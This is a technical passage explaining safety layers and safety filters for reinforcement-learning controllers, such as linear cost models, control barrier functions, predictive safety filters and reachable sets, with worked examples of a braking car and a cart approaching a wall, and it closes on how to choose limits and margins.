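The linear model predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero. That is right for the light cart, which stops when the command is zero, but wrong for anything that keeps moving. Suppose a heavy cart is 0.3 m from the wall and rolling towards it at 0.4 m/s, and the command $a$ is now an acceleration. After half a second its distance is

$$d' = 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2\, a = 0.1 - 0.125\,a.$$

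With $a = 0.4$ m/s², the cart ends 0.05 m from the wall, inside the forbidden strip. A model without a term for the cart's existing motion predicts 0.25 m, so the safety layer would allow the command.

The Spaceship tasks have the same problem. Training on random thrusts in all directions teaches the network how a thrust changes the distance, but its formula has no term for drift. The stricter limit had to compensate for this omission, and Dalal and colleagues say that inertia requires such a margin. The missing term is easy to add if the motion is predictable. In *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026), the user's hand moves the robot even when its motors do nothing, so the controller adds the hand's predicted effect to each constraint.

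In walking robots, the effect of an action is strongly nonlinear. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared the linear layer with a nonlinear alternative on robots that had to reach goals among hazards. Linearization worked well for a three-joint arm and a drone controlled by four forces, but costs rose sharply for a four-legged robot with eight joint torques. The paper is unclear about how safety layers rank overall, because in one passage they reduce cost more than other methods and in another they rank last for safety.

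The linear model also needs a signal that changes gradually. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing algorithms on driving tasks, used a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. It fitted the linear model to this cost while the policy was learning, after a warm-up period without corrections. A linear model can overestimate or underestimate such a cost.

Suppose commands between −1 and 1 are equally common in the data, and a car leaves the road whenever the command exceeds 0.5. The best-fitting sensitivity is about 0.56. With SafeRL-Kit's cost limit of 0.02 for this layer, the largest permitted command is $0.02/0.56 \approx 0.04$, even though every command up to 0.5 is safe. If the car instead leaves the road at both extremes, above 0.5 and below −0.5, the effects cancel out, so the best-fitting sensitivity is zero and the layer permits every command.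 A measured distance to each edge of the road would avoid both errors.

### Several limits at once

A robot in a corner may have to respect two limits at once. Suppose the safe commands are those with $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.3$, and the policy proposes $(1, 1)$. The correct projection is $(0.4, 0.3)$. The single-constraint formula corrects only the larger overshoot, giving $(1, 0.3)$, which is still unsafe. Corners caused no trouble in the four simulated tasks, where the agent was usually closest to one wall.

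The formula can also fail when only one constraint is active at the solution. Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each constraint and apply the correction with the largest one. Suppose a temperature has a sensitivity of 1 to a single command, a pressure has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the proposed command would exceed the temperature limit by 0.5 and the pressure limit by 0.02. The multipliers are 0.5 for temperature and 2 for pressure, so the layer applies the pressure correction and lowers the command by 0.2. The temperature still exceeds its limit by 0.3, although lowering the command by 0.5 would have met both limits.

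The published proof does not cover this case. Its conclusion that the pressure multiplier is zero is based on the *corrected* action satisfying the pressure constraint, but the formula computes that multiplier from the *proposed* action. The error makes the choice of constraint depend on units. Expressing a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its multiplier by 100 without changing which commands are safe. Choosing the constraint with the largest ratio of overshoot to sensitivity vector length fixes the error. This ratio is the distance the action has to move. In the 2018 experiments, all the signals were distances with similar sensitivities, so both rules would probably have chosen the same wall.

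Dalal and colleagues suggest merging limits, for example by treating the smaller of two wall distances as one signal. In a preliminary test on the simplest task, this worked about as well as separate signals. They also mention that a program could try every combination of active constraints, as long as there are few of them. *CALOS* (2026) does this for a quadrotor whose action consists of three torques. At most three independent constraints can be active in three dimensions, so with five constraints there are

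$$1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26$$

combinations to check. The program can check them all in parallel, which suits training in thousands of simulations at once. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes a more general layer called HardNet, which handles several linear constraints with a closed formula.

### Corrections the machine cannot make

The projection formula ignores the range of the motors. With the earlier sensitivity of $(0.1, 0.05)$, a limit of 0.9 and the signal already at 0.9, a proposal of $(1, -1)$ gives a multiplier of 4 and a corrected action of $(0.6, -1.2)$. If both components must stay between −1 and 1, the machine can't execute this action. Clipping the second component to −1 gives a predicted signal of 0.91, which is over the limit, although $(0.5, -1)$ would have met it. The layer should therefore include the motor limits as constraints in the quadratic program, which usually means giving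 up the simple formula.

Sometimes no available action meets all the constraints. Dalal and colleagues assume that a solution exists. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) calls this a strong assumption, because a system can reach a state from which no action is safe even though the previous correction succeeded. Its layer uses a numerical solver and relaxes each limit by a slack variable $\epsilon_i \ge 0$:

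$$\min_{a,\epsilon} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-\mu\|^2 + \rho \sum_i \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i + g_i^\top a \le C_i + \epsilon_i.$$

A large weight $\rho$ penalizes violations heavily. The program now always returns an action, but that action may exceed a limit, so the method no longer guarantees zero violations.

The handheld robot also relaxes its safety limits rather than its mechanical limits, since exceeding the mechanical limits could damage it. The weight on slack has to be high enough that the controller uses slack only when there is no alternative. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) warns that a poorly tuned controller may accept a large violation to follow the original command more closely.

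When none of its 26 combinations works, CALOS executes the policy's original torques, clipped to the motors' physical limits. This protects the motors but drops the correction in the states where the quadrotor is in most danger. A slack variable would at least keep reducing the overshoot.

Dalal and colleagues also assume that the consequences of an action are short-lived, so that adjusting one or a few commands is enough to stay safe. Damping and slack made this assumption reasonable in their simulations, but it doesn't hold in general. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) points out that even without disturbances, meeting the limits at the next step doesn't guarantee that a safe action will exist afterwards.

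### A nonlinear model of cost

*Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints* (Quint, Howell and colleagues, 2021) replaces the linear model with a neural network that predicts cost from the state and action together. Its safety layer removes the unsafe part of the policy's normal distribution over actions and samples from the rest, rather than moving an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe point.

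The algorithm can find the unsafe part of the action space because each unit in the network either passes its input on or outputs zero, which divides the space into regions where the whole network is linear. The algorithm splits the action space one unit at a time and computes a quick lower and upper bound on the predicted cost in each region. If the lower bound is over the limit, the algorithm discards the region, and if the upper bound is under the limit, every action in the region is acceptable. A region still undecided after the last split needs only one further cut, because the predicted cost there is linear.

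Given enough time, this search finds an action that the network predicts is safe, if one exists. But a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ regions. In their experiments, Quint and colleagues limited the search to 200 milliseconds per action. If time ran out, they used the least unsafe sample found so far, so the guarantee no longer held. Even with this limit, a search can take long enough to restrict the controller to five commands a second.

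They first compared how well the two models predicted violations by three robots in Safety Gym. The nonlinear model detected 76% of the unsafe steps of a simple point robot, compared with 74% for the linear model. The figures were 70% and 69% for a car, and 80% and 74% for a four-legged robot. The nonlinear model also raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 20% to 30% of the unsafe steps, depending on the robot.

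The researchers then trained the point robot with each layer, starting without any data. With the linear layer, the policy became too cautious partway through training, sometimes so cautious that it took no useful action. With the nonlinear layer, the robot earned about as much reward as an unconstrained agent on two of three tasks, and its violation rate was lower by about 10% or more. On the third task, its performance began to collapse but recovered.

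The linear layer failed on reward, but its violation rate was much lower than the unconstrained agent's. Quint and colleagues suspect this was partly because the robot did so little. The comparison also tested the linear layer under conditions it wasn't designed for, with yes-or-no costs and no pre-training. The comparison is good evidence that a linear model needs suitable signals, but a 10% improvement falls far short of meeting a per-step limit.

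### Following the gradient of a long-term cost

Another way to use a nonlinear model is to improve an unsafe action in small steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), did this with the *Unrolling Safety Layer* (USL). It replaces the cost of the next step with a learned estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of the discounted cost from now on, and requires

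$$Q_c(s,a) \le \delta$$

at every step, with $\delta = 0.1$ in the experiments. With a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and a discount factor of 0.99, even a certain violation 100 steps ahead exceeds this limit. The layer can therefore react to danger much earlier than one that looks only at the next signal. But $Q_c$ is an expected value, and an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation, and no later risk, would still be acceptable.

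USL works in two stages. The training objective first pushes the policy towards safe actions by minimising

$$-Q(s,\mu(s)) + \kappa\,\max\left(0,\; Q_c(s,\mu(s)) - \delta\right),$$

with a penalty weight of $\kappa = 5$. If a proposed action still exceeds the limit, the layer changes it step by step before execution:

$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{\eta}{Z}\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a).$$

$Z$ is the size of the largest component of the gradient, so no component of the action changes by more than $\eta = 0.05$ per step. If the gradient is $(0.4, -0.1)$, the action changes by $(-0.05, 0.0125)$. The layer stops once the estimate is within the limit, or after 20 steps. Twenty steps can move a component from 1 to 0.

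Zhang and colleagues compared USL with the linear layer and other methods on six tasks, each with five random seeds. All tasks used the yes-or-no cost. The table gives the percentage of steps with a cost in tests after training.

| Task | No safety method | Linear safety layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
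| Quadrotor on a circular path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

USL had far fewer violations than the linear layer on every task. It usually earned a similar or higher reward, but on the task with hazards it earned less than half as much, 6.4 compared with 13.6. In traffic, a method that trains the policy with a separate penalty weight for each state had slightly fewer violations than USL, at 0.7%. USL also continued to commit violations throughout training, with a cost on between 0.6% and 5.4% of steps. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a safe final policy and did not try to prevent every violation during training.

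They attribute the linear layer's results to errors in its cost model and to its short horizon. The layer had neither distance signals nor the original pre-training, so the table doesn't show how well a carefully built version would perform.

The training stage contributed much of USL's safety. On the speed-limit task, the cost rate was 5% with the training penalty alone, 39% with the gradient correction alone, and 0.6% with both. The correction's small steps can repair an action that is already nearly safe, but a policy trained only for reward outputs actions that would far exceed the speed limit. USL took 2.5 milliseconds to compute an action on a desktop computer, fast enough for 400 commands a second, while the linear layer took 0.8 milliseconds.

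If USL uses up its 20 steps, the action it executes may still exceed the limit. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*. Their layer starts at the centre of an ellipsoid of safe actions and moves towards the policy's proposal. They prove that with suitable step sizes every intermediate action stays inside the ellipsoid, so the calculation can stop at any time. They also bound the remaining distance to the exact projection.

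They tested the layer on a simulated drone that learned to fly through mazes by imitating an expert controller. Before training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with it avoided the walls but never reached the goal. The proof requires a known ellipsoid, which came from a map and a model of the drone's motion, whereas USL learns its cost estimate from experience.

### Turning the action down

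Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, correct actions by shrinking them. A network called the regulator outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each component of the action, and the robot executes the product. If the policy proposes $(0.8, -0.6)$ and the factors are $(0.5, 1)$, the robot executes $(0.4, -0.6)$. As with USL, a learned estimate $Q_c$ of long-term cost guides the correction. The regulator learns by minimising

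$$\beta\,Q_c(s, \rho \odot a) - \lambda \sum_j \log \rho_j,$$

where $\rho$ is the vector of factors and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The cost term favours small actions, and the logarithm prevents the factors from falling to zero, which would bring the robot to a halt.

This objective contains no limit. To see how it behaves, suppose there is one component and the estimated cost is proportional to the factor, $Q_c = q\rho$. The best factor is then

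$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{\beta q},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With the paper's preferred settings, $\lambda = 0.0015$ and $\beta = 10$, the regulator halves an action with an estimated cost of 0.0003 and cuts one with an estimated cost of 0.01 to 1.5% of its size. It reacts strongly to small risks, but the degree of safety depends on the two weights and on the accuracy of the estimate.

The experiments used five simulated walking, running and swimming robots, which incurred a cost whenever they moved faster than a threshold. The best-known result, and the largest difference among many comparisons, is for a two-legged walker. One version of the method accumulated 126 times less cost during training than PPO-PID, which adjusts a penalty weight automatically. On the same task, that version's cost was only about three times lower than that of Safety Editor, which trains a second policy to rewrite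 unsafe actions, and another version incurred about twice Safety Editor's cost. One competing method earned more reward with the four-legged robot. All results are averages over three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Some violations remained. In a test of robustness to noise, the total cost after a million training steps rose from 412 without noise to 849 with the strongest noise, and the return fell from 2,571 to 1,510.

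Dawood and colleagues assume that smaller actions have a lower expected cost and that doing nothing is safer than acting forcefully. These assumptions suit a speed limit on a walking robot, where weaker torques usually mean slower movement, but both fail for the heavy cart rolling towards the wall, which needs a strong braking command. A projection can turn a forward command into a backward one if its model includes the cart's motion. Scaling can at most reduce the forward command to zero, which leaves the cart rolling.

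## Why a safe next step is not enough

A car is 5 m from a wall and travelling at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The only limit is that the distance to the wall, $d$, must not fall below zero. Over the next 0.1 s the car covers about 1 m whatever the driver does, so it will still be 4 m from the wall, and a safety layer that predicts only the next distance has nothing to correct. But a car at speed $v$ with brakes of strength $b$ needs a distance of

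$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The crash is already unavoidable.

Full braking would still reduce the speed at impact to about 7 m/s. The one-step layer doesn't slow the car that much, because it allows full speed until the car is about a metre from the wall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) therefore call a state unsafe if it breaks a limit or is past a "point of no return", after which no action can prevent a violation. At 10 m/s, the car passed that point 10 m from the wall.

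### States from which the car can still stop

Define

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

This is the distance from the wall at which the car would come to rest after an emergency stop. Here it is −5 m, so the car is 5 m short of the room it needs. The states with $h \ge 0$ form a *control invariant set*, meaning that from every state in the set, some action leads to another state in the set. For the car, that action is full braking, which leaves $h$ unchanged. In symbols, if $f(s,a)$ is the next state, a set $\mathcal{C}$ is control invariant when

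$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If every state in $\mathcal{C}$ is within the limits, a controller can keep a system that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ within them forever. The *safe action set* in a state consists of the actions after which the system can still stay within the limits at every later step. When $\mathcal{C}$ is the largest control invariant set within the limits, these are the actions with $f(s,a) \in \mathcal{C}$.

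Let the car's action be its braking $u$, from 5 m/s² for full braking to −3 m/s² for full acceleration. Over a time step of length $T$,

$$h' = h - \left(1 - \frac{u}{b}\right)\left(vT - \tfrac{1}{2}uT^2\right).$$

The second bracket is the distance the car covers during the step. Each metre travelled reduces $h$ by one metre if the car coasts, by half a metre if it brakes at half strength, and not at all if it brakes fully. At 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the safe actions are as follows.

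| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2 m | all, including full acceleration |
| 11 m | 1 m | coasting or any braking |
| 10.5 m | 0.5 m | braking at about 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 m | full braking only |
| 5 m | −5 m | none |

A check of the next distance alone would allow every action in all five rows.

For most machines, nobody can calculate the exact safe action set. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish it from the *provably safe* action set, which contains only the actions that a given test can verify. This set may leave out some safe actions, but it must never include an unsafe one. Every action in it must also lead only to states that have a verified action. An agent that starts in a state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, therefore has one available at every step until the episode ends.

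A smaller invariant set reduces performance but not safety. If the designer calculates $h$ with $b = 4$ when the brakes can achieve 5, the car has to stay further back, but it can still always stop. Verification methods address the separate problem of proving that a set is invariant for a real machine.

### Control barrier functions

The table allows the car to accelerate at 12 m and requires full braking only 2 m later. A *control barrier function* makes the transition gradual. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, together with a limit on how fast $h$ may fall. In continuous time, a common form of the condition is

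$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The smaller $h$ becomes, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it is not allowed to fall at all. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) describes the purpose of this limit as *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the set stays there.

For the car, $dh/dt = -v(1 - u/b)$, so the condition becomes

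$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

At 12 m and 10 m/s, $h$ is 2 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the car must brake at $5 \times (1 - 2/10) = 4$ m/s² or more. The condition is linear in $u$, as it is for any system whose rate of change depends linearly on the action. A quadratic program can therefore find the smallest correction, as it does for the one-step layer.

Reinforcement learning usually works in discrete steps, and there the condition is

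$$h(s') \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of $h$ that the system may lose in one step. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value, so it can't become negative. Suppose the car may lose 10% per step of 0.1 s. Then $h$ may fall from 2 m to 1.8 m, and the step formula gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{u}{5}\right)(1 - 0.005\,u) \le 0.2.$$

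The smallest solution is $u = 3.98$, again about 4 m/s². If the policy proposes coasting, the filter brakes at that rate instead. The required braking rises to 4.4 m/s² over the next second and a half, then falls as the car slowly approaches the wall. The discrete condition contains a term in $u^2$, which has little effect here, but such terms can make the correction harder to compute in other systems.

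The permitted decrease determines how early the filter acts. A car coasting at 10 m/s loses 1 m of $h$ in each 0.1 s step. With a limit of 10%, it must start braking once $h$ falls below 10 m, which is 20 m from the wall. With a limit of 50%, it can coast until it is 12 m from the wall. A limit of 100% only requires the car to stay in the invariant set, so it can coast until 11 m. The effect of a given percentage also depends on the length of the step. With steps of 0.01 s, a limit of 10% also lets the car coast until 11 m.

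*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a similar condition to a robot hand that turns an object between its fingers. A neural network estimates a safety value $Q(x,u)$ for each state and action, and the filter requires

$$Q(x,u) \ge \beta\, Q(x, \pi_{\text{safe}}(x)),$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a fallback policy and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. An action must keep at least a fraction $\beta$ of the safety value that the fallback action would have. For the car, whose fallback is full braking, $\beta = 0.9$ corresponds to the 10% rule. A larger $\beta$ makes the filter intervene earlier. The filter looks for an acceptable action by sampling along a line between the proposed action and the fallback.

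The hard part is finding a suitable $h$. The distance $d$ alone doesn't work, because its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't include the braking. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, treats such constraints separately under the name "higher relative degree". With steps of 0.1 s, the 10% rule applied to $d$ doesn't require a car at 10 m/s to brake until it is just inside 10 m, which is too late. Below 9.75 m, the rule requires more braking than the car can provide. Subtracting $v^2/(2b)$ solves both problems, because $h$ then depends on the car's speed and the strength of its brakes. A robot with many joints has no such simple formula.

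### An escape plan at every step

A *predictive safety filter* accepts a proposed action if it can find a sequence of further actions that brings the system to a state known to be safe (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*). It needs no explicit formula for the safe set. The method comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, executes the first action of the plan, and then plans again.

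Let $a_{\text{prop}}$ be the proposal and $N$ the number of steps in the plan. The filter solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_{\text{prop}} - a_0\|$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i,a_i), \quad s_i \text{ and } a_i \text{ within their limits}, \quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_T.$$

The *terminal set* $\mathcal{S}_T$ contains states from which a simple known controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. For the car, it could contain all states in which the car is at rest in front of the wall, with a controller that keeps the brakes on. Only the first action appears in the objective, and the others show that a safe way to continue exists.

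Suppose the policy always proposes coasting, and the filter plans 30 steps, or 3 s, ahead.

1. At 12 m, the filter finds a plan that coasts to 11 m, brakes fully for 10 m and stops 1 m from the wall. It executes the proposal unchanged and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup.
2. At 11 m, coasting still leaves exactly enough room to stop, so the filter accepts it again.
3. At 10 m, no plan that starts with coasting avoids the wall. The closest first action with a valid plan is full braking, so the filter brakes.
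4. If at some step the filter finds no new plan of full length, it looks for one that is a step shorter. With an accurate model, the unused part of the previous plan always qualifies. The filter can go on shortening the plan until the system reaches the terminal set.
5. In the terminal set, the simple controller takes over until the filter finds a full-length plan again.

Even with a perfect model, the fourth step may be necessary, because Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require the system to stay in the terminal set after reaching it. In their drone simulation, the terminal set was all heights of at least 1.5 m. A drone that is descending when it arrives there may sink slightly below 1.5 m before its controller levels it off. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, explains that if the terminal set is control invariant, a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid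 plan at the next.

The planning horizon must also be long enough. The car takes 2 s to stop from 10 m/s, so with a horizon of exactly 20 steps, every valid plan must begin with full braking. The filter would then brake fully even 100 m from the wall. With a longer horizon, the terminal set can be small and simple, but the filter has more to compute at every step.

*Model predictive shielding*, a variant that needs less computation, simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, instead of searching for an escape. It then checks that the result stays within the limits. This works well for the car and the wall, but if the backup policy can only brake, the filter may stop the car when steering around the obstacle would have been better.

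### Plans based on a learned model

The plans so far have assumed a perfect model. When Wabersich and Zeilinger use a model learned from data, they make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan, because errors accumulate and the controller needs room to correct them. With their settings for the drone, the limits were 1% stricter one step ahead and about 20% stricter after twenty steps. The filter also excludes plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the remaining errors are small enough and the first plan exists, the system respects its limits throughout with a chosen probability.

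The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The agent had to swing it from hanging straight down to upright, at 180°, without letting it pass 190°. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. The model started with 10 data points from around the hanging position, and every full-length plan had to end with the pendulum near that position and almost still. At first the filter allowed only cautious swings. After 120 episodes they had about 18,000 data points, and a filter with the improved model allowed a complete swing-up.

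In the second test, a simulated quadrotor learned to descend quickly to a point 0.2 m above the ground, with a minimum height of 0.175 m. The data for the model came from random commands at a safe height. The drone touched the ground many times in 240 learning episodes without the filter, but stayed within the limits in every episode with it. The result is encouraging for a system with ten state variables, although the researchers supplied a suitable terminal set, and a real drone would also face gusts and sensor errors.

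If the real system departs from the assumptions, there may be no valid plan of any length. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model can leave the system without a valid plan. They add a second planning problem, in which slack variables relax the limits so that a solution always exists. They prove that following this solution leads the system back towards states in which the original filter works. The smallest achievable penalty on the slack measures how far the system is from those states, so the method combines planning with a barrier function.

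### Checking every possible outcome

A single predicted path can appear safe when an error in the prediction would put the system in danger. A *reachable set* contains all the states the system could be in after a given action, allowing for every error and disturbance within stated bounds. Exact sets are hard to compute, so the check normally uses a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one.

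Suppose the car's speed could be anywhere from 9.8 to 10.2 m/s, and its brakes could deliver anything from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². If it coasts for one step from 12 m, it will be between 10.98 and 11.02 m from the wall. In the best case it then stops after 8.7 m, more than 2 m short of the wall. In the worst case it needs

$$\frac{10.2^2}{2 \times 4.5} = 11.56 \text{ m},$$

which is about 0.6 m too much. The check rejects coasting, although the predictive filter with its single estimate accepted it. Full braking from 12 m stops the car at least 0.44 m short of the wall, so it passes the check.

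Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to extend such a check indefinitely. The program can compute a control invariant set in advance and test whether every reachable next state lies in it, or it can follow the reachable sets along a planned sequence of actions until they all fit inside a safe terminal set. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues take the second approach in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method learns a statistical model and computes regions that contain the predicted trajectory with high probability. A terminal set guarantees that a safe action remains available at every step. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart.

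The sets can grow quickly along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that some learning-based methods are overly cautious because they predict uncertainty from Lipschitz bounds, which assume the fastest possible change everywhere.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead works backwards from the forbidden states to find all the states from which no choice of actions can avoid them. The remaining states form the largest control invariant set. A standard way to calculate this set is to divide the state space into a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points, while the ten variables of the drone model would give $10^{20}$. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced their filter partly to avoid this exponential growth.

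### Comparing the three checks

| | Control barrier function | Predictive safety filter | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | a model and a valid $h$ | a model and a terminal set with its controller | a model with bounds on all errors, and an invariant or terminal set |
| Computation at each step | one constraint on the next step | a plan over the whole horizon | sets over the whole horizon, or a test against a stored set |
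| Caution | depends on $h$ and its permitted decrease | low with an accurate model, a long horizon and a large terminal set | increases with the error bounds |
| Moving obstacles | $h$ must include their motion | the plan must avoid their predicted positions | the sets must include all positions they could reach |

Caution can make up for an imperfect model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², while the filters are still set for 5. A predictive filter without stricter limits lets the car coast until it is 10 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With the 10% barrier rule, the car starts braking at 20 m and never needs more than 3.8 m/s², so it stops in time. Xu and colleagues study this kind of robustness mathematically. Even with this rule, brakes that deliver only 3 m/s² would be too weak. A reachable-set check that allowed for brakes between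 4 and 5 m/s² would also have stopped the car in time, and so would a predictive filter with enough margin.

The barrier condition usually takes the least computation to check, but this advantage shrinks when $h$ is a neural network and the robot has many joints. *FAITH* (2026) points out that finding the closest acceptable action at every step then takes a lot of computation. It trains a second network to output the correction directly. This network learns to change a proposed action as little as possible, with a penalty for breaking the safety condition, and it returns an action even when none meets the condition. The method is fast, but any guarantee holds only up to the networks' errors.

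Moving obstacles change what counts as a safe state. If something approaches the car at 2 m/s, it covers 4 m in the 2 s that the car needs to stop. The car therefore needs a gap of 14 m, and at 12 m it can no longer stop in time. The obstacle may still hit the car after the car has stopped. If the obstacle can go anywhere, there may be no control invariant set in which contact is impossible. Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often settle for *passive safety* or legal safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. Passive safety would require the car to be at rest before any contact.

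A stored escape plan also remains valid only while the obstacle stays within the region that the filter predicted when it made the plan. If a pedestrian steps outside this region, the old plan may lead straight to them. Predicting every movement a pedestrian could make avoids this problem, but the predicted region may then cover the whole road within a few seconds.

### Computing the safe actions in advance

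A controller that sends hundreds of commands a second may not have time to compute a plan for each one. Schäfer and colleagues do the planning offline, before training. They use model predictive control and a mathematical model of the machine to find all combinations of state and action from which the machine can still stay within its limits. They call this set the *feasible state-action space*. For the car at 10 m/s, it would include every action at 12 m, only full braking at 10 m, and no action at 5 m.

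During and after training, a filter replaces each proposed action with the closest one in this set. The filter is deterministic, and the learning algorithm doesn't have to solve a planning problem at every step. Like a separate cost, the set can in principle be reused for other tasks.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory system with one degree of freedom. They report that the agent explored successfully and that its policy converged stably on the physical hardware. This evidence is useful because many safe exploration methods have been tested only in simulation.

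It is less clear whether the approach would work for larger machines, because here too the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, one position, one speed and one command make a million combinations, but an arm with seven joints, each with its own position, speed and command, has $10^{42}$. The calculation would need a compact approximation of the set, and someone would have to show that the approximation contains no unsafe actions. The set would also need to be recalculated if the limits change or the machine wears.

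### Correcting an action without a full model

All of these methods need a model of how the system moves. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little an agent can know and still avoid every violation. They consider systems of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. The function $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and is completely unknown. The agent has partial knowledge of $g$, the effect of the action. It knows which directions an action affects and has bounds on how strongly.

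They prove that the current state alone isn't enough to guarantee safety, even if $g$ is fully known. At the edge of the safe set, whatever action the agent chooses, $f$ might be strong enough to push the system out. Knowing the most recent movement and action changes this. Just before the present moment, the system moved at the rate $\dot x^- = f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{last}}$. If the agent now changes the action to $u$, the new rate is

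$$\dot x^+ = \dot x^- + g(x)\,(u - u_{\text{last}}).$$

The unknown $f$ has dropped out, because its effect is already part of the measured movement.

Their controller leaves the proposed action unchanged as long as a known barrier function is above a threshold. At or below the threshold, it changes the previous action by enough to make the barrier function rise at a chosen minimum rate. Take the light cart with an unknown wind pushing it towards the wall. Its distance is shrinking by 0.3 m/s, and the controller must make it grow by at least 0.05 m/s. Lowering the speed command by 1 m/s changes this rate by somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. The controller assumes the weakest effect and lowers the command by

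$$\frac{0.3 + 0.05}{0.8} \approx 0.44 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the effect is stronger, the cart simply moves away from the wall faster.

In simulation, the researchers compared the controller with several adaptive methods on an unknown system with a single state variable. The controller was safe from the start, while the other methods first had to collect data. The researchers also combined the controller with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm on a four-dimensional model of a turning vehicle. The agent had no violations during training, whereas CPO reduced the time spent in unsafe states but didn't eliminate it. After training, the agent took about as many steps to complete the task as the others.

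The guarantee holds only under strong conditions. The learning algorithm acts at discrete intervals, so the guarantee applies to it only in the limit as the interval between measurements approaches zero. The correction may also exceed what the motors can deliver, in which case Ray, Nakahira and Kar suggest starting it further from the edge. The theorem also requires the actions to be able to change every component of $\dot x$ independently and at once. The light cart meets this condition because its command sets its speed directly. The theorem doesn't cover the braking car, which has two state variables, distance and speed, but only one command. Braking changes its speed at once but its distance only gradually.

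## Choosing the limit and its margin

All of these checks enforce a limit chosen beforehand, such as 0.1 m for the cart. The designer must choose which quantity to constrain, the *true limit* it must never exceed, and a stricter limit for the safety layer. The gap between the two limits is the *margin*. Dalal and colleagues point out that in a data centre, the layer can enforce a lower temperature than the operator's maximum, which leaves some slack. If the operator allows up to 27 °C and the layer aims for 25 °C, a reading of 26 °C is within the true limit but shows that the system is using some of its margin.

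Engineers should record the two limits separately. If the software contains only the number 25, a later engineer can't tell whether raising it to 26 would just reduce the margin or would damage the servers.

Choosing which quantity to limit needs as much thought as choosing the value of the limit. Heat in the windings damages an overloaded motor, but many motors have no sensor there. Current is easy to measure, but the damage depends on how long it flows, so a fixed limit on current either forbids harmless short peaks or permits a harmful long overload. Similarly, a limit on the distance between a robot's tool and a wall does not stop the robot's elbow from hitting the wall.

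### Where true limits come from

Many true limits come from equipment ratings, such as the largest torque a joint can bear. The manufacturer may already have built a reserve into a rating, so a designer should check what the rating covers before adding a margin.

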